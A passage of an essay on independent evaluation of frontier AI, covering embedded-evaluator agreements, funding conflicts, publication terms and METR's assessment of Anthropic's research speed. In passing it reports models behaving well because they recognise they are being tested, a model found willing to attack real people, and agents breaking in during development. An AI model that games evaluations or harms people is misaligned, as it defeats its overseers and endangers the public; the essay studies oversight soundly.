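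The risk also depends on the company. Two developers could have identical models, but one might monitor all its agents and the other only some. A test of the model would give the same result for both, although the second company would face more risk. To discover the difference, an evaluator would need to see which agents each company monitors and what staff do when the monitoring raises an alarm.

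Apollo's third reason is evaluation awareness. If a finished model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as how the behaviour developed during training.

The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument well, because it happened during development. But evaluators don't always have to be inside a company to find serious problems. The UK's AI Security Institute found in its own tests that Claude Mythos 5 would attack real people. An embedded evaluator might also have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because someone studying a different training run might never have seen those agents. Apollo's argument therefore supports broad access more than it supports placing evaluators inside the company.

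### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Anthropic started with METR in October, and OpenAI announced a more limited programme in November.

The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) describes Anthropic's terms in detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They can study how the company trains its models and whether its safeguards work in practice. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

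The agreement excludes information about customers, legally privileged communications with lawyers and details of the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic can share architectural details that seem important for assessing a risk, but only if someone in the company explicitly approves. Anthropic's other evaluators receive less information, and for the narrowest projects Anthropic decides what they need.

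OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four organisations it chose for its programme. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. The fourth, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of AI models and will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

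The agreements with Apollo and Transluce are narrower than METR's agreement with Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks, from early December |
| Main access | Most internal tools and systems | At first, selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, plus selected tests and records |
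| Getting more | Anthropic must approve architectural details | Apollo can ask to speak to more employees | Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an OpenAI employee. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. It can use at least one unreleased OpenAI model, read many transcripts from past training and test runs, and apply some of its own tools. The two organisations intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

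OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a developer could also use them to exclude a troublesome critic. 春夏冬 mentions no similar rule for METR's staff at Anthropic, only that the team is small and works under enforceable contracts.

If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take concerns directly to the committee. Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, which gives the company a reason not to refuse too often. An appeal to a committee outside the project is much better than none, but the committee is still part of the OpenAI organisation.

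METR's planned work at OpenAI would give it more freedom within a narrow area. OpenAI intends to let METR study misbehaviour in its largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns from scores for its actions. METR would set its own priorities and could examine checkpoints, records of the model's actions and the results of monitoring. But OpenAI chose the run, so METR would probably miss the worst behaviour if it occurred in a smaller one.

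Critics said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If another employee approaches them, they have to inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Some employees with safety concerns would surely be reluctant to come forward on those terms.

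OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but agreed that it fell short of the promise. The programme's terms are better suited to checking specific claims, as Apollo plans to do, than to finding problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement.

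### Why developers limit access

Some information could help criminals, such as a working method for getting around a model's safeguards. Other information has commercial value. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives details about training and computing power as examples, and presents deep access for a few evaluators as an alternative to publishing everything.

Anthropic is particularly careful about architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors. METR, for example, has staff at Anthropic and plans to assess OpenAI. A researcher who had seen how one company solved a problem might unintentionally hint at the solution while discussing the same problem at another. Anthropic therefore requires METR to keep the embedded team's work separate from the rest of METR's staff.

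Anthropic says that architectural details have a high risk of leaking and are usually of little use for assessing risk. This is probably true most of the time. But if a new design let a model do most of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators who rely on the chain of thought would urgently need to know. The company can approve an exception then, but only if METR knows enough to ask or an employee thinks to mention the design.

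The limits on access to lawyers' communications and customer data are easier to defend. A company that shares its lawyers' advice with outsiders can lose the legal protection for that advice. Customers have not agreed to let an evaluator read their conversations, although those conversations might contain the best evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. A developer could partly address the privacy problem by removing names and private details, or by running the evaluator's searches itself and returning only the counts.

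OpenAI's limits on conversations and internal messages are harder to justify when the subject is the company's own conduct. Messages can show when staff first noticed a problem and how managers responded, which official documents often leave out. But they also contain personal matters and unrelated secrets. A company that won't open its whole messaging system could still let evaluators search the channels of the teams that handle safety incidents.

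Similar concerns can keep information from public authorities. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee in a letter of 4 December 2026 that Anthropic could not provide METR's unredacted report on the company's research speed. She wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and she accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard to verify. Even members of Parliament must therefore rely partly on METR's judgement.

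These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer could offer worse terms next year. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 ways governments could support the access and independence of embedded evaluators.

### What to settle in writing first

Payment and publication need terms of their own. An evaluator should also agree on the following before starting work:

- The exact versions. The agreement should name the harness as well as the checkpoint and safeguards, and oblige the developer to report any change during the test.
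- The starting date. If working accounts arrive two weeks late, a six-week project loses a third of its time. The period should begin when the evaluator can actually use the systems.
- The records. An evaluator who can search all the logs from a given month can estimate how often something went wrong. One who sees only transcripts that the developer selected can't, even if there are thousands of them.
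- Conversations with staff. Both sides should know which employees the evaluator can approach, whether a manager will be present, and whether an employee can raise a concern without telling the company first. The developer should promise in writing not to punish anyone for talking.
- The approval of evaluators. The developer should list its grounds for rejecting someone, decide by a fixed date and give its reasons.
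- Requests for more access. The agreement should say who decides, how quickly, and who hears an appeal. A refusal that takes five weeks to arrive is of little use in a six-week project.
- The evaluator's own material. The developer should say whether it will keep the test questions and promise not to train on them.
- Interruptions. Automatic systems may mistake a test for an attack and close the account, so the evaluator needs someone who can reopen it the same day. The agreement should also say what happens if the developer ends the project early, including whether the evaluator can keep its notes and tell the public that the work stopped.

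## Paying for tests without buying the result

An evaluator with excellent access may still write a mild report if it depends on the developer for future work. It can soften the report without anyone suggesting it, and may not even notice.

### Who could influence the tester

Every source of money gives somebody a chance to influence the tester, though the signs would differ.

| Who pays | Who could lean on the tester | How it might show |
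|---|---|---|
| The vendor under test (Jepsen's clients) | The vendor, by not returning | Paid reports are milder than unpaid ones about similar products |
| Many vendors, to enter a test or use its logo (several security laboratories) | The largest vendors, or all of them together | More products win awards, although attacks are no easier to stop |
| Readers (NSS Labs) | Big subscribers | The tester covers only products that big companies buy |
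| Donors (METR) | Donors with shares in AI companies, or with strong views about AI | The tester avoids subjects that would embarrass a donor |
| The state (the UK's AI Security Institute) | Ministers who want to protect an industry or an alliance | Awkward reports come out late or not at all |
| A common pool (mostly a proposal so far) | Whoever controls the pool | Lenient testers get most of the work |

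Security laboratories can charge vendors to enter a test or to advertise an award. Charging for the award gives a laboratory more reason to lower its standard. Suppose it tests 20 products, gives seven of them an award and charges $10,000 for use of the award logo. If all seven winners buy it, the laboratory earns $70,000. If it lowered its standard until 14 products won, it could earn $140,000. An entry fee of $3,500 would also raise $70,000 from the 20 vendors, whatever the results. The laboratory would still have some reason to be generous, because vendors that do badly may not enter again.

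Having many customers makes a laboratory less dependent on each one. If 20 vendors pay equal fees, the laboratory loses only 5% of its fee income when one leaves in anger. But several may leave at about the same time, as they did from MITRE's evaluations.

NSS Labs sold its reports to companies that were choosing security products. These customers wanted to know which products failed, so the laboratory had a good reason to be strict. But a tester that depends on sales has to hide its results from everyone who hasn't paid. This is a serious drawback for AI because many of the people at risk will never buy a report. The closure of NSS Labs is only weak evidence that readers won't pay enough, because the laboratory had also faced several lawsuits.

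### Jepsen's case for taking vendors' money

Jepsen often works for the company whose product it is testing. In its ethics policy, Jepsen admits that this creates pressure for positive results, since few companies like to see their products criticized. It also describes two opposing pressures. A vendor learns nothing from a tester who consistently finds no problems, so it has no reason to hire one. Companies also often believe that a positive report may look tampered with, so they encourage Jepsen to find faults.

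Payment also gives Jepsen more time to read the documentation, write harsher tests and work out with the vendor's engineers why a test failed. Jepsen names the funder in every analysis and refuses to write sponsored content.

Whether this argument works depends on what the client wants. A strict tester is more useful to a vendor that hopes to fix faults before its customers find them. But a vendor that only needs a favourable report for its website will prefer a lenient tester, and its customers may not notice if they don't look closely.

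Some of Jepsen's past results fit the argument.

| Analysis | Who paid | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Redis, 2013 | Nobody | Lost more than half of the confirmed data in one test |
| MongoDB, 2013 | Nobody | Lost two of about 5,700 confirmed writes at the strictest setting |
| RethinkDB, 2016 | Vendor | Did well in the usual tests, but a harder one exposed possible data loss |
| Aerospike, 2018 | Vendor | New mode passed hundreds of tests after a fix, but could lose data if clocks differed too much |
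| MongoDB 3.6.4, 2018 | Vendor | New feature worked with strong settings but not with the defaults |
| YugabyteDB 1.1.9, 2019 | Vendor | Three safety problems |
| MongoDB 4.2.6, 2020 | Nobody | Lost data with the defaults, and made errors even at the strongest settings |
| Redis-Raft, 2020 | Vendor | 21 issues, including total data loss |
| TigerBeetle, 2025 | Vendor | Two safety problems, but exceptional resistance to disk damage |

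All six vendors that paid got a report describing at least one weakness, and the Redis-Raft report is among the harshest in the table. Vendors evidently can't buy a spotless report from Jepsen. But the table covers only nine of the 49 analyses Jepsen had published by the end of 2025, and they weren't chosen at random.

Even a complete table would not settle whether payment softens Jepsen's findings, because vendors decide whether to hire Jepsen, and those that want only praise probably stay away. According to Jepsen's *Services*, clients can also pay for private analyses, which the public never sees. Jepsen chooses its unpaid subjects itself and may pick products whose claims look doubtful. Paid work gets more time, so it should uncover more faults. If payment also made Jepsen slightly gentler, the two effects could cancel out in the table.

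The two later MongoDB reports show how hard it is to interpret such comparisons. The report MongoDB paid for was much milder than the unpaid one two years later, but the payment doesn't necessarily explain the difference, because Kingsbury found the later errors in transactions of a kind that version 3.6.4 didn't have. To isolate the effect of the money, somebody would have to assign testers and ways of paying them at random. Four economists did roughly this with pollution auditors in India.

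### The experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors visit three times a year and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

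The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, but for 233 of them the researchers and the regulator changed the system in several ways:

- The regulator assigned the auditors at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent teams went back and repeated a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

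The researchers could measure how honest the auditors were by comparing their readings with those taken by independent teams. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* explains that these teams used the same technology and standard procedures as the auditors, and covered six water pollutants and three air pollutants.

Duflo and colleagues found that under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically above it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report. The regulator changed its rules in 2015, and J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says that the rules now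 require random assignment.

This is much stronger evidence than any comparison of Jepsen reports, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. But those plants got all the changes at once, so the main result doesn't show how much central payment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

Jepsen's argument clearly failed in Gujarat. The plants were required to have an audit and wanted a reading below the limit, so they had reason to hire auditors who found nothing wrong. Few outsiders could notice that the readings were suspiciously good. AI developers that invite evaluators voluntarily may be more like Jepsen's clients, who want to know about their faults or to impress a sceptical public. If laws require evaluations, some developers will want only the certificate, and Gujarat will be the better comparison.

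Regulators could copy parts of the experiment for AI. A second evaluator could rescore a random fifth of the transcripts from a test, or rerun a fifth of the tasks. A judgement that a model's overall risk is low would be much harder to recheck. Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable testers, but very few organisations can currently evaluate a frontier model.

### Unpaid and paid evaluators

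METR refuses money from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, which it can't accept from employees of frontier AI companies, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But it does use "significant free tokens" from developers. Similarly, Transluce says that neither it nor its staff will accept payment for its pilot at OpenAI, but that OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and workspace.

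Free tokens used only to test the model that produces them are not really a gift to the evaluator, much as a magazine earns nothing by borrowing a car to review it. But METR also uses its free tokens for research and engineering. Those tokens are worth money to METR because it would otherwise have to buy them or do less work. The $400,000 worth of tokens in the Hugging Face investigation shows how large the amounts can be.

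Apollo Research takes the opposite view in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they would be in an established industry, and says it generally asks clients for the market price. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

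FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, also charges developers, partly because it doesn't want charitable donations to subsidise them. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10% of the organisation's total. An organisation with such a cap could lose all these clients and still have at least 90% of its income. The cap is probably a better safeguard than a promise to ignore the money, and outsiders can check it in the accounts.

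Evaluators broadly agree on the minimum conditions for independence. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It says that AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that they may pay a fixed fee for the evaluation but no payment should depend on the findings. Anthropic likewise says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

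### FrontierMath and the undisclosed sponsor

An undisclosed payment is worse than a disclosed one, because readers can't take it into account. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers. The best models solved about 2% of them. A month later OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

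Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and paid for 300 of the problems, owned them and could see nearly all the solutions. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

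Most people learned of the arrangement in January 2025, when a contractor complained about it online, as Fortune (2025) reported. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the project. According to the complaint, as described by The Decoder, they had not known about OpenAI's role. The contract only partly explains this, because it would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu admitted in a reply to the post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the organisation had made a mistake.

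Outsiders had thought the test was secret from developers, but OpenAI, the developer with the highest score, owned it. They couldn't judge whether that mattered until they knew about it. None of this proves that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that the score was wrong.

To address this, Epoch AI set aside 50 problems and withheld the solutions from OpenAI. This makes it harder to train on the answers, although OpenAI still receives the questions and could ask its own mathematicians to solve them. The set is also small. A score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so comparing a model's scores on the two sets could expose a large advantage on the other 250 problems but might easily miss a modest one.

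Epoch AI still works for OpenAI, which hired it in 2026 to audit the FrontierMath data. Epoch now publishes a list of such contracts and promises to disclose sponsorship and access to data. Jepsen's rule of naming the funder in every report would have prevented most of the trouble. An evaluator that follows this rule can't sign a contract that lets the sponsor decide when to disclose its funding.

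### Why refusing money is not enough

An unpaid evaluator can still have something to lose. Suppose a developer invites an evaluator back each year with probability *r*, and the relationship ends the first time it doesn't. The probability of at least one more engagement is *r*, the probability of at least two is *r*², and so on. The expected number of further engagements is therefore

*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r*/(1 − *r*).

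If *r* is 0.9, the evaluator can expect nine more engagements. A harsh report that lowers *r* to 0.8 would reduce that number to four, and one that lowers it to 0.5 would reduce it to one. So even a small risk of annoying the developer can matter a lot to an evaluator that hopes for a long relationship.

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the evaluator is paid. If each engagement pays $200,000, going from nine engagements to one costs the evaluator $1.6 million. If the work is unpaid, the evaluator still loses eight years of access to unreleased models. An organisation that exists to study such models may value access more than a fee, since it can look for money elsewhere but only the developer can provide access to its unreleased models.

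Transluce will soon be in this position, because it will have to write its report on the pilot at OpenAI while hoping for the broader assessment planned for 2027, whose details are not yet settled. It has promised to publish any refused requests for access, which gives readers some way to notice pressure.

The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 are illustrative, and the real effect of a harsh report could be small or even positive. Five months after METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, the company gave METR much deeper access. A developer that wants the public to believe its evaluators has a reason to keep the critical ones, which is also Jepsen's argument. But METR had criticised only the report's reasoning, not its conclusion. We still don't know how a developer would treat an evaluator that called its best model too dangerous to release.

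Refusing payment also doesn't guarantee an evaluator control over the text. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final version.

The two sides could weaken the incentive by agreeing in advance on several years of access, whatever the findings, or by letting someone other than the developer decide on renewals. Under either arrangement, a harsh report would affect *r* much less.

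### Donors, friends and former colleagues

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answered no. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they checked.

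The same essay traced METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, and SE Gyges says its main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR emerged. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. SE Gyges suspected that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admitted having no proof.

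These points are not equally strong. METR acknowledges the social ties, and it's easy to see how they could affect someone's judgement. The connection through donations is less direct, and SE Gyges offers no evidence that a donor asked METR to change a finding. Perhaps the essay's best objection is that a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access no matter who METR's donors are.

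In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) made a broader case against the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that inspected oil companies. He then applied METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether full disclosure would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment".

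Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $47.8 million from one donor, Coefficient Giving, since 2022. That is more than 95% of the donations for which it gives an amount. Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it may profit if the industry it studies grows. It discloses both facts, but readers still have to decide how much they matter.

They may not even know which way to correct for it. Donors who own shares in AI companies could benefit from reassuring reports. But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its donors worry about AI catastrophes and might welcome alarming reports. Some donors may have both motives.

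Job changes create similar problems. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives several examples:

- One of the people who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed was talking to Anthropic about a job.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on its models' powers of persuasion later helped to write a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
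- Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns its stake, it has an interest in a company that assesses its competitor, although nothing in the announcements shows that it has any control.

METR mostly responds to such criticism with disclosure. It says it reduces conflicts where it can and reports the rest, and the job talks became public because METR mentioned them. Years before the plan to embed its staff, it had also made clear that nobody should regard its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum answered Bak-Coleman by pointing to the forum's standard, AEF-1, in which he found several gaps.

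A ban on former employees of AI companies would deprive evaluators of expertise, because much of the knowledge of how to train frontier models is inside those companies. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a company join a panel's discussion but not vote on the recommendations that those ties affect. An evaluator could adopt a similar compromise by letting a former OpenAI employee explain how a training system works and leaving the judgement about OpenAI's risks to others.

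### Pools and clearinghouses

Several people have proposed collecting money from all the developers and letting somebody else choose the evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the leading companies. Even $10 million would pay for 25 times as many tokens as METR used in the Hugging Face investigation. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to move on after a set period.

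A later American plan comes closer to the system in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers and assign the auditors their work. If the clearinghouse ignored developers' complaints when assigning auditors, an auditor could write a harsh report without losing future work.

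Neither plan removes all the pressure. With a single pool, an evaluator the managers disliked might have no other source of income, so the managers would need clear rules for choosing evaluators and an appeals process for those they rejected. Money from a pool also doesn't give evaluators access to a developer's internal systems. Developers would have to promise the same access to any evaluator the pool sent, including one they would never have picked.

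The American plan also makes the fees optional. If strict audits led developers to withdraw, the clearinghouse would lose income, and its managers would face the same temptation as a tester who hopes for another contract. The plants in Gujarat could not escape a strict auditor by leaving the scheme, because the regulator required an audit.

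## Agreeing on what may be published, and when

Even an evaluator funded by a neutral pool usually has to sign a confidentiality agreement before a developer will show it anything secret. The agreement's terms largely determine how much the public learns. Database testers and security researchers have faced similar questions for years, and several have standard terms that apply whatever they find.

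### Jepsen's terms

Vendors that hire Jepsen can comment on the test design and read drafts of the report, which helps catch mistakes, such as a setting the tester misunderstood. Jepsen also includes the causes, related bugs and workarounds that vendors suggest. But vendors can't change the results. Jepsen reports it if a database returns out-of-date data, and has final editorial control over every public analysis.

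Until July 2024, Jepsen publicly promised only that it could veto publication if it and the client couldn't agree on the text. Its *Ethics Policy Update* explains that Jepsen had never used this veto and its contracts had given it final approval since 2016.

The difference between a veto and editorial control matters when a vendor refuses to accept a finding. Suppose the vendor's first choice is a report that omits the finding, its second is no report, and its last is a complete report. A tester with only a veto can block the incomplete report, but then nothing is published, and the vendor gets its second choice by refusing to agree. A tester with editorial control can publish the complete report anyway. The vendor knows this from the start, so it has little reason to refuse.

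Once Jepsen has written an analysis, the client can postpone publication by up to three months to understand and fix the faults, correct the documentation and get the new version to users. Customers may go on losing data in the meantime, and some could protect themselves without waiting for a fix if they knew about the fault. In 2020, for instance, MongoDB's customers could avoid some of the losses by choosing safer settings.

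Jepsen names the funder in every report so that readers can allow for possible bias. It also publishes all its code, but it doesn't reveal that a contract exists unless the client consents. This is because people could misread a delay. If Jepsen announced in January that it was testing a database and hadn't published a report by June, many would assume that the results were terrible, when perhaps the tests had only taken longer than planned and the client had then used its three months.

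Readers can't count tests that nobody announced. Vendors can also buy private analyses, so published reports may give too favourable a picture. Suppose 30 vendors hire a tester and ten of their products do badly. If eight of those ten vendors had paid for private analyses and the other 22 vendors had paid for public ones, readers would see two bad results out of 22, or 9%, when the true proportion was a third.

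Medicine had a similar problem with unpublished drug trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Jepsen could do something simpler and publish the number of private analyses it completes each year, without identifying any client.

### Deadlines for security flaws

The faults that Jepsen finds mostly do harm by accident, so publishing them helps customers and rarely helps anyone else. Security flaws are different because criminals can read the reports too. If researchers publish a flaw immediately, attackers can use it before the vendor has a fix. If they tell only the vendor, the vendor may put off the repair for years because no customer knows enough to complain, and someone else may find the flaw in the meantime.

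The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the vendor privately and publish after an agreed or announced delay. This only works well with a firm deadline. A vendor that can extend the delay until it feels ready has little reason to hurry, so the researchers have to be willing to publish even if no fix exists. Giving every vendor the same period also saves researchers from negotiating each case and stops powerful companies from getting more time than others.

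The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of flaws to vendors. It normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not there is a fix. It may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard.

Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, and Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk. The next month, Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that are about to release a fix.

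Since 2021, if a vendor fixes a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero has waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that customers have time to install the fix. Vendors get only seven days to fix flaws that attackers are already using. By the team's own count, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. The deadline may not be the only reason vendors got faster, but most can evidently meet it.

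In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date its 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. Many products contain components from other companies, and the makers of those products were often slow to adopt fixes that already existed for the components. Early notice gives them time to prepare.

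Jepsen does the opposite when it keeps contracts secret. Both policies make sense, because Project Zero announces a flaw it has already found, whereas Jepsen would be announcing a test that might find nothing.

### What the AI agreements say

AI developers mostly protect their secrets with a redaction right, which lets them have specified information removed from a report before publication. This is weaker than a veto over the whole report, but an evaluator that controls every conclusion in its report may still be unable to show readers the evidence.

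Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI kept a general veto over publication in the agreements they announced in autumn 2026. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot block the reports of METR's embedded team, though EconoTimes notes that the company can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. OpenAI lets its assessors publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

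| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's general terms, with details from Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | METR published its November assessment a week after the work ended | OpenAI receives the report before its release | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Grounds for redaction | Any non-public information in the November assessment, but narrow categories under the October agreement | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but in Apollo's case not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
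| Veto | None | None, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | None, but Apollo can't always publish what employees say |
| Right to describe redactions | METR can say whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions | Apollo can explain how they affected its conclusions |
| Who sees the full text | METR and Anthropic | Transluce, OpenAI and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Apollo and OpenAI |

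A developer that can ask for a delay should also accept a limit on its length, as Jepsen's clients do. Even three months is a long time in AI, because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce has accepted an unusual restriction against publishing any results about it. Suppose OpenAI's alignment tests worked well on its released models but missed serious deception in the internal one. Transluce could then publish only the results for the released models. Its report would be accurate, but readers might wrongly conclude that OpenAI's tests were reliable in general.

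The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so someone with authority over OpenAI would at least hear about the problem. The two organisations could improve this arrangement by letting the ban expire when OpenAI releases the model, or after a fixed number of months if it never does. Transluce also plans to document its working conditions in the format specified by AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard.

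Apollo Research will publish two reports on its pilot at OpenAI, including the questions it could not assess. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This is a good rule but will be hard to enforce. Most embarrassing facts about a company's internal work are also confidential, so the company can usually give an acceptable reason for removing them.

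Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some check is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken or out of date. But the rule lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm embarrassing claims about itself. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. It would be better if OpenAI also had to give a reason, since readers otherwise can't tell whether it refused because the claim was false or because it was embarrassing.

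The right to describe redactions is useful because it lets an evaluator tell readers how much its conclusion depends on the missing passages without revealing them. If the conclusion doesn't depend on them, readers can mostly ignore the redactions. If it depends heavily on them, readers know that they are being asked to trust the evaluator's judgement. METR had to tell its readers this in November 2026.

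### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's attempt to find out how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. As Brinsa points out, they did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information.

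The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval accounts only for the uncertainty in each model's score, not for METR's choice of which models to include.

The estimate fell considerably, to 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

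Access to internal records also changed the result. Anthropic told METR when each model became available to most employees, so METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. The newer internal models raised the estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Someone who studied only released models would have underestimated the acceleration.

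Based on all its evidence, most of the METR team estimated that the pace was about twice what it had been, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Then Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main items it couldn't describe, and Cotra and Mowshowitz explain which conclusions those items affected.

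| Question | What METR could publish | What it had to leave out |
|---|---|---|
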